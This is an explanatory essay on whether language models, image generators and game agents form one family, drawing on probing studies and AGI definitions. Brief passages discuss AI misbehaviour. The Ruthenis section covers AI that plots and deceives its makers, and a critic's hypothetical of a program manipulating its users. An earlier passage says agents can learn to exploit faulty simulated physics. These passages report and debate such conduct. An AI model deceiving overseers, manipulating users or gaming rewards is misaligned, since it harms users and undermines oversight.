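TraDo beat Qwen2.5 at mathematics. It came close on one programming test but was well behind on another, scoring 22.7 to Qwen2.5's 31.1. SDAR was already level with Qwen2.5 at mathematics, so rewards don't explain all of TraDo's lead there. Rewards made the biggest difference in programming. Another version of TraDo, also trained on long worked solutions, reached 87.4 on MATH500, but comparing it with Qwen2.5 isn't fair because Qwen2.5 had no such training.

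In a separate experiment, the team tuned a diffusion model on worked solutions with the blanks in different places. When the blanks followed the order the model tended to fill them in, it solved 54.4 per cent of the MATH500 problems. With randomly placed blanks and the same amount of computation, it solved 45.1 per cent. The team's explanation is that language depends on what came before. Diffusion models don't have to write from left to right, but much of the reason to write in that order comes from the text itself.

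### Language and pictures in one system

*UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) joins a language model to a diffusion image generator and trains both on the same reward. The Qwen language model has 3 billion weights, and the image generator has 1.6 billion. A small connecting network turns the language model's internal vectors into input for the image generator.

The language model reasons about a short request and writes a fuller description, which the image generator uses to make a picture. A program scores the picture, and GRPO compares the score with those of other attempts at the same request. The resulting advantage is applied to both the tokens of the description and the denoising steps, so the language model learns which descriptions lead to good pictures.

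The team tested the system on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The score was 0.69 before training on rewards. After training, it was 0.80 using only the image generator's steps and 0.85 when the language model reasoned first. Reasoning helped most with positions, where the score rose from 0.35 to 0.50. None of the training requests were identical to GenEval's, but they had the same form, so the gains on ordinary requests may be smaller.

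UniRL-Zero is weaker evidence for unity than DiffusionGemma because its two parts have separate weights and produce output in different ways. In DiffusionGemma, a single set of weights does both jobs. HiDream-O1-Image also handles words and pictures in a single transformer.

### Transformers that play games

The boundary around game-playing agents started to blur in 2022 with DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. The team turned everything into tokens, including button presses and the robot's joint angles, and trained Gato to predict the next one. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

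Most of those experts were AI agents that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning, usually one for each task. Gato handled a wider range of tasks than AlphaZero, but it learned to play games by imitating records of those agents' play.

The same is true of the chess program in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues. They had Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion evaluations, and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict them. To play, the program estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without looking ahead. On Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

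A transformer can therefore store in its weights much of what a search would find. But Stockfish had to do the searching first, whereas AlphaZero produced its own training targets and improved them as it learned. The network design matters less. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, replaced its convolutional network with a transformer and kept the search and the self-play data.

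General language models can play games too, since the text they learn from includes chess games and strategy guides. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none, but another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Earlier that year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the video game Pokémon Blue, using software that gave it extra information about the map. These results show that language models can play games, but they aren't a guide to how well the best models play today, because those models have improved a great deal since.

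General ability doesn't guarantee skill at a particular game. DiffusionGemma, which can solve most of the problems in a mathematics competition, solved none of the Sudoku puzzles its developers gave it. After they trained a small set of additional weights on Sudoku, it solved 84 per cent. Although this is only one small model and one type of puzzle, the result resembles AlphaZero's situation, where the training method carries over to a new game but the skill has to come from more training.

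### Training agents in generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 replaces the game with a video generator. It creates a scene from a written description, then generates what happens next as a person or an AI agent moves around. AlphaZero needed programmed rules and MuZero learned a hidden model of them, but an agent in Genie 3 needs neither because the video generator produces the result of each action.

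The worlds are still limited. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says that both show "what a viewer would see, not what is". This is a serious problem for training, because an agent rewarded in a world with faulty physics can learn to exploit the faults, and those skills would be useless elsewhere.

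A narrower system, Dreamer 4, has come closer to a complete merger. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a transformer on recordings of people playing Minecraft to predict how the screen would change after each action, with a form of the flow-matching loss used for image generators. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning entirely inside those predictions. In the real game, the agent mined diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, though in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts. Dreamer 4 is hard to assign to one of the three types because it combines the kind of network used in language models, the loss used for image generators and the reward-based training used for game-playing agents.

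### A family tree with merging branches

Alexander's evolutionary tree gives every AI system a single line of descent. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he uses it to answer people who argue that AGI must be far away because language models can never become it. He asks how far back a design that could become AGI would have to branch off. Little would need to change if it could share the transformer with today's chatbots, but a good deal more would if it could share only deep learning.

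Alexander's estimate of a 25 per cent chance within three to five years comes from a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. A common way to write it is

chance of waiting more than *s* further years = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

where *t* is the number of years since the last advance of the same size. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, which leaves 25 per cent for an arrival within three years. Deep learning, by Alexander's dating, was sixteen years old, and the same sum gives a 25 per cent chance within about five.

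He answers the objection that the easy discoveries come first by saying that the number of researchers has grown fast enough to make up for it. He also expects a new design to spread quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger systems, and companies now have the computers to do that right away.

The formula is very sensitive to the starting point. The time needed to reach a 25 per cent chance is 16 months when counting from the first chatbots of 2022, but more than 20 years when counting from the neural networks of the 1950s. The estimate therefore depends on how deep the fault in current systems goes, which is what Alexander's opponents dispute. The formula also estimates the time until some advance as large as the transformer, which might not be the advance AGI needs. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that there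 was about a 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing, as Transformer reports. If two are missing, the expected wait is longer than the formula gives for one.

The hybrids raise a different difficulty because they draw on more than one line of research. DiffusionGemma takes its weights from Gemma 4, removes noise gradually using a method from work on images, and ends its training with reinforcement learning. Its developers trace its use of blanks and random tokens to BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill gaps in sentences. Even an ordinary chatbot combines two older lines of research, since its network is based on the transformer and its reward training comes from the same research that led to AlphaZero.

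The ancestry of these systems therefore looks more like that of bacteria, which pass genes between distant relatives, than like a family tree of animals. Alexander's question about the last common ancestor then has several answers for the same pair of systems, depending on which part is traced. An AGI could be closely related to language models in its network but only distantly related in how it learns.

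This also affects the forecast, because Lindy's law is applied to the years between new branches, and two existing branches can join much sooner, as they did when Google converted Gemma 4. If AGI needs a combination of known methods, as Marcus expects, the age of the transformer is little help in predicting when someone will find the right one. But the hybrids don't bring AGI closer if it needs a method that nobody has invented.

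### Which differences remain

Developers can now change the network design, the order of generation and the use of rewards in both language models and diffusion image generators. The remaining differences between the two are mostly in computation and speed. Diffusion needs several times more computation than autoregression to learn text from scratch, while autoregression is slower for a single user. Both also get skill from the same source, because they begin by learning to restore data that people made.

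AlphaZero stands further apart because it built up its ability from random play. The hybrids that came closest to it all began with someone else's skill. Gato copied other agents, the chess transformer copied Stockfish, Dreamer 4 started from recordings of human players, and TraDo started from a model that could already write. Learning from random play requires a task in which beginners sometimes succeed and an exact rule decides who has won. Board games meet both conditions in a way that conversation and picture-making do not. Judging by the hybrids, language models and diffusion image generators belong together, and game-playing agents are more distantly related, though the other two have borrowed their methods.

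## Do the three learn similar models of the world inside?

The hybrids show how much of a system developers can change while keeping its abilities. Systems with different designs could still belong to one family if their networks learn to represent the world in similar ways. To find out whether they do, researchers have to look at what happens between a network's input and its output.

### Reading a network's internal state

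Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers read them with a probe, a small predictor trained to infer a fact from the activations alone, such as whether White can capture Black's queen in a chess position. They run the chess network on thousands of positions, record the activations, train the probe to match the right answers, and test it on new positions. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

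A successful probe proves little by itself. Even a network with random weights passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a powerful probe may unscramble it and compute the answer. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and compare the results with those from an untrained network. A harder problem is that activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Researchers check for this with an intervention, in which they change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, run the rest of the network, and see whether its output changes to match.

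### A board position inside a transformer

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to continue records of Othello games. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over lines of the opponent's discs caught between two of the player's own. The network learned to predict moves as a language model predicts words, so it serves as a simple stand-in for one. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board.

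After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. At the seventh of the eight layers, the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes on an untrained network. The team also changed the network's activations so that the probe's prediction for one square changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations alone. The intervention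 also worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

These probes were small neural networks, and linear ones did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe, which takes a single weighted sum of the activations, can't pick out black discs. Linear probes trained to predict "mine" or "yours" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, and adding a vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

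From about the middle of the game, however, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represented the full board correctly. Besides a model of the board, it had apparently learned a shortcut for finding legal moves on crowded boards.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied any human concepts in its network from one. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to search the network for the parts of Stockfish's scoring function and 116 other concepts. They measured success with r², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

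Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth of the 20 layers in a well-trained network. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they became more accurate from layer to layer. The network therefore looks ahead to some extent before the search begins. Early in training, its evaluation depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important later.

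The probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns. Their largest overestimates of White's position, compared with Stockfish's scoring function, all came when White could take Black's queen. The scoring function can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it.

McGrath and colleagues used only probes, so they could show that AlphaZero's activations correlated with the concepts, but not that AlphaZero used them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed the activations towards a known strategic concept and found that the network solved more puzzles that called for that concept.

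They also searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people might not have. They kept those that carried information missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

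| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to its natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later.

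The study was small, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so part of the improvement could be luck. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. Still, the results suggest that AlphaZero's chess partly overlaps with human chess, and that people can learn at least some of what doesn't overlap.

### Depth in an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion represents the depth of a scene, although it was trained on flat pictures with no information about distance. They generated pictures with it and used other AI models to mark the main object in each one and estimate how far away everything was. They then trained linear probes to predict the marked object and the distances from Stable Diffusion's activations.

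In the interventions, the team shifted the main object or the whole depth map inside the network while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The table gives averages for the trained network's probes, the best results for the untrained network's probes, and medians for the interventions.

| | Main object: overlap (1 is perfect) | Depth: error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 0.85 | 0.47 |
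| Probe on an untrained network | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| New picture compared with the shifted layout | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Original picture compared with the shifted layout | 0.46 | 1.02 |

By the second of 15 denoising steps, a probe could outline the main object, while the picture still looked like noise to a person and the specialist model could find nothing in it. The interventions worked well only in the first few steps, which fits the idea that the network sets the layout first.

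Stable Diffusion represents a scene's layout more crudely than the Othello network represents the board, and the interventions moved objects only approximately. Chen and colleagues also studied an old version of Stable Diffusion. Its attention layers represented depth more clearly than its convolutional layers did, so newer image generators built from transformers may well represent depth too.

### The convergence hypothesis

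In all three cases, a network learned to track something that was not labelled in its training, and there is evidence that it used this information. But a chessboard and a hotel room have little in common, so these results don't show that the networks' models of the world are alike.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the models of the world inside different neural networks are becoming alike. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Texts and pictures are like different shadows of the same things, and the hypothesis is that large networks trained on either will converge on one statistical model of the reality behind both.

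To measure similarity, the team ran 1,024 pictures through a vision network and their captions through a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations were closest to its own, and they did the same for its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. A photograph of a husky with two of the same neighbours in both lists contributes 0.2 to that average.

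Language models that were better at predicting text had more in common with vision networks. The highest similarity scores were only about 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours out of ten were shared. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the similarity is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of data captures events completely, which real data doesn't. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and a picture can't express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions raised the scores, which is consistent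 with the argument.

The limits of the hypothesis also matter for the one-family claim. Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems that do well on many tasks and accept that special-purpose systems may find shortcuts of their own, so it does not cover AlphaZero. The vision networks in their main comparison had learned by methods such as classifying pictures or matching them with captions, and none were diffusion image generators.

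### Re-tests in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to how they represent the world. Some measures of similarity rise by chance when layers have more activations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a close match is more likely to occur by chance.

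To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score is

(real score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

or 0 if the result is negative. A real score of 0.40 with a shuffled score of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

The correction lowered the correlation with language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). The correlation for measures of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

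Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question.

Even the agreement about neighbours is rough. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), it drops when the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions and the number of neighbours stays small. It holds up if the number of neighbours grows too, to 1 per cent of the items. A vision network and a language model might both group dogs together, for example, while one puts dogs in similar poses closest and the other puts similar breeds closest. Agreement between two vision networks doesn't drop in the same way. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also finds much less similarity between vision and language than within either, but it confirms that the trend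 continues in newer language models, provided the captions are clean and informative.

How networks are trained also affects how similar their representations become. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained networks will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs link the same states of it. The proof concerns networks that predict representations instead of raw data, an approach LeCun favours. A text network of this type with 109 million weights scored 0.184 for similarity to vision networks, while Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model with 72 billion weights, scored 0.154. Predicting the next token is therefore a slow way to reach a shared representation, and may never reach one.

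Diffusion image generators seem to need help learning what pictures mean. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) explains that removing noise mainly teaches a network fine detail, with less emphasis on meaning. Developers have found that image generators learn much faster if training also pushes their activations towards those of a separate vision network. Engineers have therefore built in some of the similarity between today's networks.

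The same is true of some diffusion language models. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts an autoregressive model into a diffusion model by training it to fill in blanks while keeping each layer close to the original. The method relies on the original model's internal features remaining useful when the model generates words in a different order.

There is much less evidence about agents. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which looks for convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions, calls this area largely unexplored.

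### The taxi map

A network can also do its task almost perfectly and still appear to have a poor model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. They proposed legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time and often found the shortest route.

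Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is a weak test of whether a system has a model of the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a program that picked columns at random would have no such model, yet more than 99 per cent of its moves would be legal if play continued until the board was full.

Their own tests compare whole routes. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same directions should be possible from there, and if they end at different ones, some directions should work for only one of them. The transformers did badly on these tests, and when the team reconstructed the street map implied by the transformers' answers, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Forced detours also made the transformers much worse at finding routes.

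For two years this was a standard example of skill without understanding. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the most accurate of these transformers, which had trained on random routes. Their probes identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the activations to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the next move took the taxi to its destination in at least one trial. When they put an intersection and a move into the network, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than that of any other intersection for 77 per cent of streets.

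So the network had a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in layers of 1,600 activations, so their representations overlap. On long trips the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger than it. Training rides began about nine moves from their destination, while those in one test typically began 32 moves away. The network made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of these longer rides, and on 25.6 per cent of rides with forced detours. In the first test, clearing the interference from the activations cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

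This corrects the explanation for the failures, but they still happen. A driver who knows the map but loses track of where the car is will take wrong turns. Beckmann and colleagues studied only one network in detail, so other networks that fail in this way could have worse maps.

### Are the representations tangled?

Kumar and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They suspect that gradient descent tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge as several unconnected pieces. It might learn to count apples and to count coins as separate skills. In an entangled representation, changing one behaviour disturbs another that should be independent of it.

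Ordinary tests would rarely reveal this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can match on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes. If Kumar and colleagues are right, larger networks could keep scoring higher without forming better representations, and the weakness would show when they had to learn or create something new.

The earlier experiments bear on this, although they weren't designed to test it. The Othello network looks fractured in one respect, because it has a board and a separate shortcut to the legal moves. But it doesn't look badly entangled, since Li and colleagues could change a single square of its internal board and get almost exactly the right new moves. The taxi network is entangled, but in an orderly way. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so when the network treats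 one as another, its next move is often still legal.

These are small networks with simple worlds, where researchers know what a good representation would look like. Nobody knows what one would look like for everything a large language model has learned, so the hypothesis is difficult to test in large models, where it matters most.

### What this means for the one-family claim

Internal models are better evidence that the three are one family than the shared training formula was, because the loan software that also fits the formula has no inner layers in which to represent anything. But deep networks in general can probably build internal models, not just these three. The evidence that networks build *similar* ones comes mostly from language and vision, and even there the similarity is partial. That evidence gives some support to grouping language models with image generators, and almost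 none to adding AlphaZero.

A stronger case for convergence also makes it harder to argue that general intelligence is a different kind of thing. If networks become alike because they are modelling the same reality, a general intelligence should end up with a similar model. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which the activations of artificial networks resemble brain activity, and AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without training on human games.

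The faults in these internal models could support treating the three as one family, distinct from general intelligence, if all three kinds of system had them, a general intelligence lacked them, and only a new design could remove them. So far the detailed evidence of tangling comes from transformers trained on sequences, and similar studies would have to find it in AlphaZero and image generators too. A general intelligence might also have tangled models, since people get lost in cities they know.

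Whether developers need a new design depends on the cause. The taxi network failed mostly in situations very rare in its training, so training it on longer and more varied rides might fix it. If gradient descent itself is the cause, as Kumar and colleagues suspect, more data won't help, and developers would need a different training method.

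## Is general intelligence a separate kind of thing or a matter of degree?

Whether faults like those in the taxi network distinguish current systems from general intelligence depends on what general intelligence means. The working definition is the ability to learn and do roughly any intellectual task a human can, but it doesn't specify how to count tasks or how well a system must do them. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions but disagree about what to measure.

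### Four ways to measure it

In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, as in reinforcement learning. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent π can expect there, scaled to at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32 and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768.

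The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that a good learner should try simple explanations first. They also mean that skill at one complicated game adds almost nothing to the total. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Nobody can calculate this score because no program can find K in every case. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Hutter described an agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

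François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough data or built-in knowledge. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task scores

difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

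and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. The difficulty is greater when the task differs more from anything the system has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after two million. Chollet would call the faster learner far more intelligent, although their play is the same.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, rates breadth and performance separately. A system at level 1 does about as well as an unskilled person. Level 2 matches the median skilled adult, level 3 the top 10 per cent, and level 4 the top 1 per cent, while level 5 beats everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. A system can rate high on one measure and low on the other. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but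 narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors including Marcus, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

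| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doesn't show which abilities a model lacks. A model could gain 10 points by seeing and hearing better and still be unable to store anything it learned that day. Equal weights are also a choice, and a psychologist who weighted reasoning more heavily than speed would get different totals from the same tests.

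### The same systems under each definition

The next table applies the definitions to AlphaZero, Stable Diffusion and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The ratings for AlphaZero and the image generators of 2023 come from the DeepMind researchers, and the other entries are estimates.

| Definition | AlphaZero | GPT-6 Astra | Stable Diffusion | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
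| Legg and Hutter | Little better than chance outside its one game | Highest of the three, since it can act in any environment that text or pictures can convey | No better than chance, since it doesn't pursue rewards | Astra apart |
| Chollet | Low, with 44 million practice games for chess | Unclear, because nobody can measure how much its pretraining helps with a new task | Low, with a vast number of training pictures | All three together, or Astra apart |
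| *Levels of AGI* | Level 5, narrow | General, probably level 2 or higher (ChatGPT was at level 1 in 2023) | Level 3, narrow | Astra apart by breadth, AlphaZero ahead by performance |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | About 0 | Probably above GPT-5's 57 | A few points for making pictures | Astra apart |

Most rows group AlphaZero with Stable Diffusion and put the language model elsewhere. The hybrids suggested instead that language models and image generators are closely related, with AlphaZero more distant. Both groupings can be right, because the hybrids show how systems are built, while these definitions mostly measure what systems can do.

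The one-family claim is strongest under Chollet's definition, because all three systems needed enormous amounts of practice. Even so, the language model may be an exception. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. A defender of the claim can answer that Astra brought vast prior knowledge to those games, and that this lowers its intelligence under Chollet's definition.

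The answers also depend on what counts as the agent. AlphaZero's whole program, including the part that adjusts the weights, scores much higher on Legg and Hutter's intelligence formula than the chess-playing program it produces.

All four definitions put general intelligence on a scale. Even under Google DeepMind's distinction, a system could move gradually from narrow to general by learning to do more kinds of task. Someone who thinks general intelligence is a different kind of thing therefore needs another argument, based on how such a system works.

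### Ruthenis's argument from human beings

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis starts from the original reason people worried about AGI. Humans can steer the world towards their goals, plot and deceive, and fight bitterly over small differences in values. A more capable system of the same sort could do all this better. Ruthenis therefore defines the dangerous systems by their likeness to humans. The only known examples are humans and some human groups.

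Optimists had argued from studies of language models that these fears were misplaced. They found no sign in the models of a hidden planner, a "homunculus" that works out what its makers want so it can deceive them, and argued that gradient descent would never produce one. Ruthenis accepts both points but draws the opposite conclusion. If general intelligence requires that kind of planning and language models lack it, then they are not on the way to general intelligence, and their good behaviour is weak evidence of how an AGI would behave. By the same reasoning, studying gorilla brains would not teach anyone how to win an argument about moral philosophy with a person.

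Ruthenis predicted that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without their becoming agents or threatening humanity, but that such models would never revolutionize technology or invent whole new fields of science by themselves. Ruthenis attributed the safety and the weakness to the same cause. Developers would eventually look for a design without the weakness, and a small adjustment might be enough to produce one. They would still think of the result as "just a language model" and trust safety findings that no longer applied.

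The argument is valid, but its main premise comes from the people it is meant to rebut. It shows that if AGI requires hidden planning, a system without hidden planning is not an AGI. It provides no independent evidence that language models lack hidden planning or that larger ones will lack it.

Ruthenis's account also fits the three kinds of system unevenly. It describes the missing ability as searching repeatedly for the actions that best serve a goal, which AlphaZero did, but only in board games. Language models had the breadth that AlphaZero lacked, while image generators had neither breadth nor goals. If AGI is broad knowledge joined to a search for good actions, each half already exists in some current AI system, which makes it harder to defend the claim that AGI is different in kind.

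### Replies to Ruthenis

The early replies to the post mostly attacked its sharp division between AGI and everything else. One critic thought it more useful to ask how much goal-seeking a system needs to reach each level of ability. A program able to summarize novels might have needed to pursue goals as strongly as a chimpanzee does, and might have manipulated its users to get more novels. Instead, language models turned out to be easier to direct than any animal. The critic counted this as weak evidence, about 1.5 or 2 to 1, that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals. Someone who began at 50 per cent would move to between 60 and 67 per cent, a small change but more than "nearly no data" suggests.

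Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a technologically advanced city. The puppy grows up loyal, and the tribe concludes that the city's rulers must be friendly too. The analogy holds if language models are as different from AGI as puppies are from rulers, which is the point in dispute.

Another objection was that a language model can plan by writing out its reasoning, even though a single run of its network may be too short for complicated planning. Such a system could be very capable, and people could read its plans, provided the written reasoning matches its actual reasoning. The critic who raised this thought it about 15 per cent likely that AI able to automate research would still be unable to plan within a single run. Ruthenis replied that turning a language model into a general intelligence this way would probably take too much computation, so a new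 design would reach general intelligence first, but called this a hunch.

A historical reply seems stronger. In the 2010s, researchers studied small networks that recognized handwritten digits and objects in photographs. Much of what they learned carried over to later systems, although Ruthenis had used these networks as an example of systems whose study would reveal nothing about the algorithms inside a language model. Residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, came from image classifiers, and both AlphaZero and the transformer use them. Someone in 2010 who wanted to prepare for ChatGPT could hardly have chosen a better subject to study than neural networks.

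In response, Ruthenis conceded that the title had been too strong and narrowed the claim. The narrower claim is that researchers can learn from older networks how training works and how to look inside a network, but not which procedures a later network will learn. This is reasonable, and the Othello and taxi studies support it, since nobody could have inferred either network's internal map from the training formula. But the claim no longer gives much support to the view that general intelligence is a separate kind of thing, because it applies equally to the step from one language model to a larger one.

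Using humans as the model is also a problem because someone could instead generalize from the fact that most people care about others and have not destroyed the world. The comparison depends on a shared mechanism, and Ruthenis's critics asked which mechanism in the human brain a future AI would need to have for the analogy to hold. Ruthenis thought the burden of proof lay with the critics, given the harm a mistake could do.

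### A threshold of universality

Ruthenis's argument is based on the idea that generality, like some mathematical properties, is either present or absent. The main example is Turing completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A pocket calculator that only does basic arithmetic isn't Turing-complete, and adding more digits to its display wouldn't change that. A simple computer with enough memory is, and it can in principle compute anything a faster computer can.

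Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold. To cross it, a system needs a way to represent any new situation, including abstract ones, and a way to plan with whatever it has represented. Animals mostly learn about things by dealing with them. A monkey, for example, learns whether to eat a new fruit again by tasting it. But a person can hear the rules of an invented game and work out some good moves before playing it.

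On this view, a language model is a large collection of procedures with blanks to fill in. It can handle a new variable name or imitate an unfamiliar writer because it has procedures for handling variables and imitating writers. Gradient descent created these procedures during training, and the model can't create new ones. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something new.

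This is hard to test. A model that plays an unfamiliar game well may have trained on similar games. Ruthenis admits that enough procedures, with enough blanks to fill in, would in the limit amount to full general intelligence, and that a weak AGI would look much like an advanced system below the threshold. Only something like founding a new science would settle the question, and most people couldn't do that either.

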